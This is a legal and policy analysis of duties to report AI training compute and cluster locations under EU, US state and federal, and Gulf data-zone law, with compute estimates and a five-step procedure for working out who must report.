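These estimates are rough because many developers disclose little. Where necessary, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even the records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, so if a confident estimate is 5 × 10^25, the true figure could be above or below 10^26.

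The only figure for the end of 2026 is a projection. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a different method and forecasts 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If the number of models above 10^26 grew steadily between Epoch AI's 2027 and 2030 figures, it would reach nearly 120 by the end of 2028, which is within the other forecast's 90% range of 45 to 148.

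Growth in pre-training may have been slower than these projections assume. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes arguments that cheaper ways to improve models and a shortage of chips caused a pause. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI's You that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. By the formula above, 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take nearly five months to complete such a run.

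### Fixed thresholds as a first filter

As companies buy more hardware, more models cross a fixed threshold. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so equally capable models can fall below it. If that compute halved every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports but miss more capable models that need less compute, and lowering it would do the reverse.

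A regulator could handle a few hundred reports a year, so the growing number of reports is a weak objection to a reporting duty. The objection would be stronger if every report led to a full evaluation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose reviewing the threshold regularly and having developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training.

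Models that a threshold misses are a harder problem. *Beyond Training* summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that longer computation could let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26.

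*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the gains from longer computation level off until researchers find ways past each plateau, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. The paper still considers the problem serious enough to threaten the whole approach. Counting computation during use toward the threshold would not easily solve the problem, because the result would then depend on how each customer used the model.

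A compute threshold can work as a filter for models that reason at length before answering if it is well below the largest training runs at the time. OpenAI's o1 was an early model of this kind. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for o1 but thinks it was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have covered o1, but one of 10^26 could easily have missed it.

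Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the raw compute count for improvements in algorithms. This would deal more directly with the problem of a fixed threshold becoming outdated, but developers and regulators would first have to agree on how much each improvement was worth. A raw count avoids the need for that agreement, which is a considerable advantage when two governments must apply the same threshold to one building. The governments could set a raw threshold low and accept some unnecessary reports.

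## Reporting duties in force or proposed at the end of 2026

No American, European or Gulf law in force at the end of 2026 appears to require companies to report both the location and the AI computing power of a cluster, as the 2023 US order did. The European Union has the nearest equivalents. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of very large models, and EU energy law requires data centres to report their location, power and a rough measure of their computing capacity. California and New York laws on large models mainly require safety plans and incident reports. Several bills are before Congress, most of them on the same subjects or on electricity and water.

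### The EU's notice for large models

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission when its general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission from the day the model meets the condition, or from the day it becomes known that the model will meet it.

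For large clusters, the two-week notice period should usually begin before training does, because it starts once a company knows that it will cross the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, a company that has set aside chips for a run of this size already knows this. If the company waited until it crossed the threshold and then took its two weeks, it might send the notice after training had ended, since Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in under five hours.

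The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for the compute test means an estimate of training compute. Article 52 does not require the company to name the cluster, its operator or the country where it stands. The company sends more detailed technical documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only if the office requests it. A company may argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the company sends no notice, the Commission can classify the model after learning of it by other means. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classifies, whereas US law would have kept reports under the 2024 proposal confidential.

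The duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It applies regardless of the company's nationality or the cluster's location. An American developer that trains a model in an Emirati zone and sells access to it in France must notify the Commission, just as a French developer would. Having a foreign subsidiary do the training would not remove the duty, though it might have under the 2024 US proposal. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and answer the AI Office's questions.

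The duty does not cover models that never reach the European market. A company could train a model in a Luxembourg data centre, offer it only in Asia, and apparently not have to report it to the Commission. The duty probably does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research either.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the notification duty. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not amend Articles 51 to 55, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the Act, shows none in Articles 51 and 52. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been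 able to fine companies for breaching it since August 2026. The Commission can amend the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

### State laws on frontier models

American states took the figure of 10^26 operations from the 2023 order and attached different duties to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which share most of their structure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce the risk that their models will cause a catastrophe. Developers must also publish a report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

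None of the duties compared here requires a company to give notice of a training run. A framework describes how a company handles risk in general and need not mention any particular run. A company files an incident report after something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's parameters. A state is therefore likely to learn of a new model at about the same time as the public.

Of the three laws, only California's was certainly in effect in 2026, starting on 1 January. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months,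 of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are the closest thing to early warning in American law because they could reveal a powerful model that the company has not released, though they would not have to include how much compute the model took or where the cluster is.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and large developers must keep a statement of their ownership and business details on file with the state. Illinois's bill sets the same deadline and requires a similar filing, as well as independent audits. It was awaiting the governor's signature in early June 2026 and would have become law by the end of August unless the governor vetoed it.

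All three set their threshold by the compute used to develop a model, so moving the cluster abroad does not take the model below it. New York's Act, as the legislature first passed it, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model trained in a Gulf zone would meet that condition if its developer offered it to New Yorkers.

### Federal reviews, registers and emergency powers

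Under the voluntary scheme of Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gave agencies until 1 August to decide which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. These tests require an existing model, so the scheme gives no notice of a training run. It also has no provisions on clusters. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

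Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed binding duties in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released around the same time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would have brought most of the state duties into federal law for developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue. Developers would have sent incident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. The draft left out the ownership filings that New York and Illinois chose. It would also have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, which would probably have blocked much of all three state laws.

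Obernolte followed this in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a federal register. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a model above the threshold without a current statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

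The register would list companies rather than models or runs. A statement would give the company's names, its head office and American offices, its main owners, and people to contact. It would not cover compute or the location of any cluster, and the company would not need to file a new statement for each run. A company would have 90 days to file after first qualifying. If it qualified by starting a run of 10^26 FLOP on a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s, the run could finish two months before the statement was due.

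The bill would also require large developers to send the Under Secretary summaries every three months on the risks of using their models internally. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would have access to the company's records and systems, and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. These reports might well describe a current training run, but the bill does not require them to state its compute or location.

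This omission is odd because the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the Secretary would have to know about a training run to suspend it in time. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, only Congress could extend the bill to cover them.

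The FRONTIER Act applies abroad more effectively than the 2024 proposal. It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" (in American law, trade between states or with other countries) and has no nationality test. An American company's Emirati subsidiary that trained a model in a zone and sold access to Americans would be a frontier developer in its own right. A foreign company with no American business would probably remain outside the Act.

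However, the bill's definition of an affiliate may leave a gap. It covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", whereas California's law covers direct and indirect control. Read literally, the bill would not count the revenue and spending of a parent that owned its training subsidiary directly, so a new subsidiary with little revenue could argue that it was not a large developer. This looks like a drafting error that a later version could easily correct.

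Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Developers would also have to enter the model in a public register kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The bill defines frontier models by what they can do and sets no compute threshold. The government would receive a working copy of the model, which is far more than a compute report contains, but only after training was over.

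| Rule and status | Trigger | Who files, and with whom | When the government first hears of a model | Training site abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52: applies since August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | Provider, with the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing it will cross the threshold | Covered if the model is for the EU market |
| California SB 53: in effect since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Developer, with the Office of Emergency Services | Usually at release | Covered; location is not part of the trigger |
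| New York RAISE Act: in effect from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Developer, with the state | Usually at release | Covered if the model has a link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315: awaiting signature in June 2026 | 10^26 operations | Developer, with the state | Usually at release | Location is not part of the trigger |
| Executive Order 14409: voluntary | Cyber capability | Willing developers, with federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | Makes no difference |
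| FRONTIER Act: bill | 10^26 operations | Developer, with the Under Secretary | Usually at release, or in a risk summary | Covered if the developer does business with the US |
| Secure AI Act: bill | Capability | Provider, with the NSA and NIST | At least 21 days before release | Covered if the model enters US commerce |

The EU's notice is the only one of these that a developer may have to send before training begins.

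### Energy reports in the EU

Reporting rules for facilities usually set their thresholds in electric power because most of them began as energy or environmental policy. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires reporting from data centres whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. At the New Carlisle site's ratio, that is enough for about 340 H100s, or about a third of one per cent of the 2023 US capacity threshold. Every large AI cluster in the EU is therefore well above the 500-kilowatt threshold, as are many data centres that have nothing to do with AI. The duty does not cover sites outside the EU, even if a European company owns them.

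Data centre owners and operators must report each year to a European database, either directly or through their national government. The first reports were due in September 2024. A regulation the Commission adopted that year lists what the reports must contain, including the names of the owner and operator, the municipality, the installed power of the computing equipment, and the energy and water the site used. Only data centres that serve defence or civil protection are exempt.

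The list also includes "ICT capacity for servers", the closest any of these laws comes to the computing power in the 2023 order. The figure adds up performance ratings that manufacturers declare under EU product rules. But the benchmark behind these ratings tests a server's general-purpose processors, while AI training runs mostly on separate accelerator chips such as the H100. Two sites could report the same server capacity even if one had a hundred times the AI computing power of the other. The installed electrical power of the computing equipment is a better guide, but it does not distinguish AI chips from other hardware or new chips from old.

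The Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential and publishes totals. Even an official who could see both the energy reports and the AI Act notices would struggle to match models to sites. An energy report gives the site's address without listing its customers, and an AI Act notice need not include an address alongside the size of the run.

### Registration in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia requires companies that offer data-centre services to register with its Communications, Space and Technology Commission, which also registers cloud providers that control data centres in the kingdom. The government therefore learns which companies operate there, but there is no public sign that they must report their AI computing power. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain do not appear to have a published duty to report it either. Businesses there need ordinary commercial licences, and some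 need telecommunications or security approvals, but these concern the business rather than the number and speed of its chips.

A Gulf government may know a lot about the clusters on its territory without a reporting law. The Emirati national security adviser chairs G42, which owns the Stargate UAE site, and a site that draws hundreds of megawatts must arrange its supply with the state's power companies. American export licences for the chips provide another record. But this informal knowledge depends on the government's relationship with each company, and it gives a guest state no right to any information.

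### American bills on data centres

Senator Warner's other bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054), would apply to data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing capacity to power, a 25-megawatt AI site would have about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is 16% of the 2023 capacity threshold, but the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months. A 25-megawatt threshold would therefore cover many clusters that the 2023 order would not have covered.

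Operators would have to send estimates 180 days before a new site opened, early enough to be useful to a compute regulator. They would then report each year on water, monthly electricity use, peak demand, power contracts and backup generators, and the federal government would publish the results. Anyone who knowingly failed to report, or who submitted misleading information, could owe up to $100,000 a day. The bill would not require operators to report computing capacity. It defines an "AI data center" to deny such sites a tax break, but its reporting rules do not use the definition, so a reader of the reports could not tell a training cluster from a site that stores photographs.

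Under the bill, a state could elect to receive the reports and send a yearly compilation to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In states that did not, operators would report to the two agencies directly. The bill's definition of "State" includes Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau, which are independent countries with close legal ties to the United States. Palau could therefore elect to receive reports on a data centre on its own territory and pass them to the US agencies, so that both governments held the same information. The drafters probably copied the definition from older federal programmes without data zones in mind, and it is doubtful that the bill could bind an operator in Palau without Palau's agreement. Still, few proposed rules have the host country receive the report first and then share it.

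A bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, H.R. 9183, has a higher threshold of 50 megawatts but covers only AI data centres. The Senate version is the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, S. 4727. Operators would report the full range of their environmental impacts to the EPA each year. Adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites would count as one site, but the bill does not specify whether a network cable is a sufficient connection.

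This bill comes closer than the others to revealing computing capacity. The EPA would have to write guidelines for reporting a site's electricity capacity and its "performance per watt", which can be multiplied to give the site's total performance. At New Carlisle's ratio of about 6.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt, a 50-megawatt site would have a total of about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This calculation would work only if the EPA chose to measure performance in operations per second and had operators report the actual figures for each site. The bill leaves both choices to the agency. An operator could object to publication by claiming the figure was a trade secret, but would still have to give it to the EPA.

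The newest proposal is the Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced on 29 October 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, would collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres. Operators would disclose who owned each site, how much energy and water it used, and whether it stood within 1,000 feet of a home, school, hospital or national park. Those that failed to report could owe up to $1 million a day. Disclosing ownership would help a regulator find out who was behind a cluster, but the duties Edwards describes do not include reporting computing power.

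| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Information on computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy rules: in force | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | European database | Server ratings that largely miss AI chips |
| S. 5054 (Warner): bill | 25 megawatts | State that elects to receive it, or Energy Department and EPA | None |
| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 (Beyer and Barragán): bill | Over 50 megawatts, AI sites only | EPA | Performance per watt |
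| Data Center Oversight Act (Vindman): bill | Existing and proposed data centres | Energy Information Administration | None described |

The Warner and Beyer-Barragán bills don't expressly limit their duties to the United States, but courts would probably read them that way, for the same reason as with Senator Romney's bill. Vindman's bill is a measure for local communities, and courts would very likely read it the same way. An American company's cluster in a foreign zone would then fall outside all three, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered it if the company held it directly.

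None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026, and any not enacted will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before that date. The Beyer-Barragán bill may have better prospects in the next Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that Democrats will control the House from January and that Barragán sits on one of the two committees that received the bill. A 2024 version of the bill would have made reporting voluntary.

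## What a zone's founding law lets the host state ask

A host state can apply its reporting law in a zone only as far as the zone's founding treaty or statute allows. How far that is depends on what the treaty or statute exempts (the premises, the equipment, all data or only customers' data), whom it exempts (the guest state, an operator or a customer) and which powers the host keeps.

Some exemptions replace the host's law with the guest's, so the host's reporting rule no longer applies. Others leave the host's law in place but stop officials from enforcing it. Diplomats, for example, must obey the local speed limit, but the host can't prosecute them for speeding. In a zone with the second kind of exemption, the host's law might require an operator to file a report that the host has no way to obtain.

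The host state usually keeps its authority over anything the founding law doesn't mention, because it had full authority over the site before the zone existed. The court in the *Lotus* case also refused to presume restrictions on a state's independence. Neither Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia nor Bahrain's 2018 law mentions computing capacity, and law firms' summaries of Saudi Arabia's draft law don't either. The host's power to ask for a chip count, a power bill or a training log therefore depends on whether an exemption in the founding law covers that record.

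### Estonia's premises in Luxembourg

The 2017 agreement, which the Chambre des Députés printed in full with the government's commentary, protects premises, equipment and data. Article 3 makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg can't search them or seize anything there. No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or other dangerous emergency. Article 5 gives the equipment immunity from "every form of legal process". Article 6 treats everything Estonia stores there as state archives, which are also inviolable. It also bars any restriction on the site's communications.

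If Estonia trained a model in its data embassy in Luxembourg, Luxembourg could not send inspectors to count the chips or seize the training logs. A Luxembourg reporting rule could still apply in principle, because the agreement between the two countries does not replace Luxembourg's law with Estonia's. Suing Estonia to enforce the rule would probably not help, since states are generally immune from foreign courts for their public acts.

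Luxembourg could still learn about the cluster in other ways. As the data centre's owner, it could measure how much power Estonia's space draws. The agreement also defines the protected equipment as Estonian assets for storing data "which will be agreed upon by the competent authorities of the Parties". The grammar leaves unclear whether the two governments must agree on the equipment or only on the data. If they must agree on the equipment, Luxembourg's state IT centre would hear of any large purchase of AI chips before Estonia installed them.

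The agreement gives individuals no immunity, as the government's commentary confirms. Luxembourg could therefore question a technician who lived there, though Estonia would object to any question about what its archives contain.

The agreement might not protect a commercial training run. It defines the equipment as belonging to Estonia and used for storage. Article 7 also forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose, which is to host Estonian data and information systems. Renting the space to a private developer to train a model would probably fall outside that purpose. If the two governments could not settle a disagreement by negotiation, three arbitrators would make a final and binding decision.

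### Customer content in Bahrain

Bahrain exempts much less. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), available in English from the Ministry of Legal Affairs, applies foreign jurisdiction only to "customer content". This means the software, data and other material that a foreign customer or its users transfer to a cloud provider, and any "computational results" they derive from the service. A model's parameters are the result of a computation, so they are customer content, as are the code and training data that the customer uploads.

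The courts and authorities of a customer's home state have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content, but only after Bahrain's Council of Ministers has designated both that state and the data centre. The World Economic Forum gives Switzerland as an example of a state whose law can apply.

The decree does not exempt the building, the chips or the cloud provider. Bahrain could therefore require a provider to report its cluster's location, computing power and electricity use, although it has no published rule requiring this.

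Bahrain could probably also ask for the provider's own business records, such as invoices, because the customer did not transfer them and they are not results of the customer's computation. An invoice shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. If a customer rented 50,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips would have performed about 1.0 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, which is roughly the 2023 US training threshold. Bahrain could make this estimate without reading any customer content, but it could not tell from the invoice whether the customer had trained one large model, trained several small ones or served a finished model to users.

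The provider's monitoring data could help answer that question, since training and serving use the chips in different patterns. It is less clear whether Bahrain could demand these data. The provider creates them, but they describe the customer's computation, so a customer could argue that they are content.

Bahrain also learns of some foreign inquiries. When a foreign court or authority orders a provider to disclose customer content, the provider must send a copy of the order to Bahrain's Attorney General as soon as practicable. If a foreign regulator ordered a provider to disclose the logs of a training run, Bahrain would learn of the order. It would not learn of a routine report that the developer filed at home, because the provider would receive no order.

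The exemption depends on which company rents the chips. A customer qualifies only if it is a legal entity under the law of a designated foreign state. If an American developer rented through a Bahraini subsidiary, its content would apparently remain under Bahraini law, so Bahrain could ask for the training logs as well.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia's draft law combines protection for foreign governments' premises, as in Luxembourg, with foreign jurisdiction over customer content, as in Bahrain. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) held a public consultation on it from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The draft calls zones "hubs". Private hubs are for foreign states, while extended and virtual hubs are for large AI and cloud companies with customers around the world (CST, 2025).

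There is no public sign that the draft has become law. CMS's legal guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not enacted, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025) notes that the law would take effect 60 days after it is published in the official gazette. Even if Saudi Arabia published it in early December 2026, it would not apply until February 2027.

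CMS points out that the draft, despite its title, would not regulate AI systems or models. Any duty to report a training run to Saudi Arabia would therefore have to come from another law or from the agreement that sets up a hub.

### Private hubs

Under Articles 3 and 4, a guest state would run a private hub for its exclusive use after signing a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. The agreement would set immunities for the hub's "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", according to the draft quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. This list is longer than Luxembourg's because it includes staff, and "technology stack" most naturally includes the chips. Saudi Arabia might then have no right to question anyone in the hub or count anything there. But an agreement could give narrower immunities, so the law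 alone does not settle what Saudi Arabia may ask about a particular private hub.

Saudi authorities could enter the hub in an emergency. *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025) gives fire and national emergencies as examples, and *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Singh, 2025) adds floods and cybersecurity threats. None of these would justify a routine inspection to count chips. A cybersecurity threat is the easiest to interpret broadly, since officials might claim one if they suspected someone was using a model in the hub for cyberattacks.

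Saudi Arabia would have a better claim to know how much power the hub used. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), Saudi Arabia would protect the hub and provide it with necessary resources, and the guest would have to run it without compromising Saudi infrastructure. A cluster that draws hundreds of megawatts could strain the local grid, so Saudi officials could reasonably ask about its planned demand even if they could not ask what the power was for.

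### Extended hubs

An extended hub, under Articles 5 and 6, suits a commercial training run better. A company would operate the hub for itself or its subscribers under the guest state's law. Saudi Arabia would make agreements with the guest state and the operator, and the guest state would have to ensure that the operator followed the applicable laws and international best practice.

The summaries differ on how far the hub's protection would extend. Al Tamimi & Company reads the draft as applying the private-hub provisions unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges unclear, and Singh describes the protection as limited. If Al Tamimi & Company is right, chips might have the same immunity as in a private hub when the agreement does not mention them, so Saudi negotiators would have to ask for a right to capacity reports.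 If the privileges are narrower and guest law covers only the data and services, a Saudi rule on equipment could still apply.

The operator would remain subject to Saudi law outside the hub, unless Saudi Arabia specifically exempted it. Suppose the operator uses half of a building as an extended hub and the other half for ordinary cloud services. A Saudi reporting rule would clearly cover the ordinary half. Saudi Arabia might also demand an inventory of the hub's chips from the operator's office in Riyadh, because the office is outside the hub. The guest state would probably call this a way around the agreement.

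### Virtual hubs

Under Articles 7 and 8 of Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, an approved company incorporated in Saudi Arabia would host content for foreign customers in a virtual hub. Each customer's home state would have exclusive jurisdiction over that customer's content. Saudi Arabia would have to approve the home state for this purpose but would not necessarily need a treaty with it, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

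A virtual hub's chips and power supply stay under Saudi law, but it is less clear that the records of a training run fall outside it. The draft, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, limits foreign jurisdiction to customer content, meaning software, data and other material that customers store, transmit or process in the hub. O'Connell describes the foreign law more broadly, as covering hosted "services" too, but chips and a power connection are not services that a customer hosts. They are equipment used by a Saudi company on Saudi land, so Saudi Arabia has authority over them by both territory and nationality.

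Saudi Arabia could not normally demand training logs and parameters that the customer stores in the hub, because they are customer content. The provider's invoices probably are not customer content, so Saudi Arabia, like Bahrain, could use them to estimate the size of a run. If the customer kept its logs in California instead, the hub law would not affect them, but Saudi Arabia would still have little power to obtain them.

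One virtual hub could serve customers from several states. France would have jurisdiction over a French customer's content and India over an Indian customer's, but neither would have authority over the whole cluster. A French official who knew the size of every French run in the hub still could not calculate the hub's total capacity, which only Saudi Arabia could require the provider to report.

Article 10 would give these powers to a "competent authority", which the Council of Ministers would choose. According to O'Connell, the authority would keep a register of all hubs, with their foreign states and agreements, approve each virtual hub, and monitor compliance with standards on security, privacy and lawful conduct. The register would list each hub but apparently not its number of chips. The authority could ask for a chip count before approving a virtual hub, when the company seeking approval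 would have good reason to answer.

Singh also reports that providers would have to keep detailed records and be ready for audits. Al Tamimi & Company's outline includes no such duty, so Singh's account is weak evidence that the authority could inspect records of computing capacity.

### Security reservations and termination

Saudi Arabia would keep a right to "take action" over customer content in a virtual hub if its authorities reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state", or interference in another state's internal affairs. The threshold is low because the harm or interference need only be possible, and the right is broad because it also protects other states. If Saudi Arabia had evidence that a customer was training a model to attack a neighbour's power grid, it could probably demand the logs or stop the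 run.

However, the reservation is a poor basis for routine reports. Most large training runs are harmless, so a duty to report all of them would be hard to justify as action against a harmful act. Saudi Arabia would also need some information before it could reasonably suspect a particular run, and the most useful information would be in the content that it could not normally see. Invoices and power records could help by showing which customers were using enough computing power to deserve a closer look, though they would not prove that a run was dangerous.

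Pinsent Masons also describes a general clause stating that nothing in the law would prejudice Saudi Arabia's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. Saudi Arabia might rely on this clause to require virtual hubs to report for security reasons. The clause would be less useful against a private or extended hub, because a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty.

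Under Article 9, the Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased. Pinsent Masons says the law would continue to apply for at least 120 days after termination so that customers could move their data. Al Tamimi & Company and Reed Smith are more precise, saying that the length of this period depends on the type of hub. Al Tamimi & Company reads the 120 days as applying to virtual hubs, with the bilateral agreement setting the period for private and extended hubs.

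Termination would therefore not give Saudi Arabia quick access to the records of a run. A virtual hub's customer content would stay under foreign jurisdiction for 120 days, subject to the reservation on harmful acts, and the customer could move its logs and parameters abroad in that time. The customer might also have time to finish the run, since about 24,400 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in 120 days. The threat of termination may be more useful to the host than termination. An operator that has spent billions of dollars on chips has a strong reason to answer questions from a government that can close its hub, even if no law requires it to answer.

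Bahrain's decree sets the same 120-day period after the Council of Ministers excludes a foreign state or data centre, and does not limit the grounds for exclusion. Estonia has far more protection under its agreement with Luxembourg, which either government can end only with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand over the equipment and archives to Estonia's representative.

| Zone | What is exempt | Closest provision to a capacity report | Protection after notice or termination |
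|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's premises in Luxembourg | Premises, equipment, stored data and communications | Both governments may have to agree on the equipment | 24 months from notice |
| Bahrain | Customer content | Council of Ministers designates each data centre | 120 days |
| Saudi private hub (draft) | Potentially staff, premises, communications, data and technology | Register of hubs; terms of the bilateral agreement | Set by the bilateral agreement |
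| Saudi extended hub (draft) | Data and services, and possibly everything exempt in a private hub | Agreements with the guest and the operator | Set by the bilateral agreement |
| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | Customer content | Approval of each hub | 120 days |

How freely the host can add a reporting duty later also depends on the form of the founding law. Bahrain can amend its decree alone, whereas Luxembourg would need Estonia's written agreement. Saudi Arabia would be able to act alone for virtual hubs but would need the other state's written agreement for private and extended ones.

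### Zones without a published law

The United Arab Emirates has no published statute or treaty of this kind. Aletihad's *G42 launches Digital Embassies and Greenshield, enabling remote, immediate AI deployment* (2026) reports that G42 promises its government customers "full legal authority and control" over their data and systems wherever the hardware is. But a company's contracts cannot exempt anyone from Emirati law, so unless the Emirates grants an exemption by statute or treaty, it can require reports on a G42 "digital embassy" as it can on any other data centre on its territory. The same applies to the mutual data embassies that India and the Emirates are exploring, for which no legal text appears to be public.

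## Who receives the report: guest, host, both or neither

A company must report only if a state with authority over the site, the company or the market for its model has a reporting rule that covers the company. The zone's founding law limits what the host state may ask, but it does not decide whether anyone must report. The answer often differs between a cluster and a training run on it, so it helps to apply the same steps to each separately.

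### A procedure in five steps

1. Identify the operator of the cluster, the owner of the chips and the developer of the model. One company may be all three.
2. Find where each one is incorporated and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
3. Find which state's law governs the facility (the building, chips and power supply) and which state's law governs the content (the data, code and model parameters).
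4. List every state with authority over a company, the facility or the content, and every market where the developer plans to offer the model. For each, check whether a reporting rule exists and whether this company, with this cluster or run, meets its trigger.
5. Check for exemptions, both in the reporting rule and in the zone's founding law.

Most reporting rules apply only to certain kinds of company, so the first step is to identify the companies involved, which can be hard. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) describes a plan by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to make up to 50 megawatts of capacity available in the kingdom's first "AI Zone" by 2028. A joint offer like this does not show which company will own the chips or which will run them, and the name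 "AI Zone" does not mean that foreign law will apply inside. The brand does not establish nationality either, since Amazon contracts with many cloud customers in the Middle East through a Luxembourg company.

Exemptions come last because each one usually restrains only one state. The immunities of a private hub might stop Saudi Arabia from demanding a chip count, but they would not excuse an American contractor in the hub from a duty to report to the United States.

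A reporting rule's limits also still apply when a zone adopts the rule. If a hub agreement applies American law inside the hub, a company there must file an American report only if the American reporting rule covers that company.

### Five invented cases

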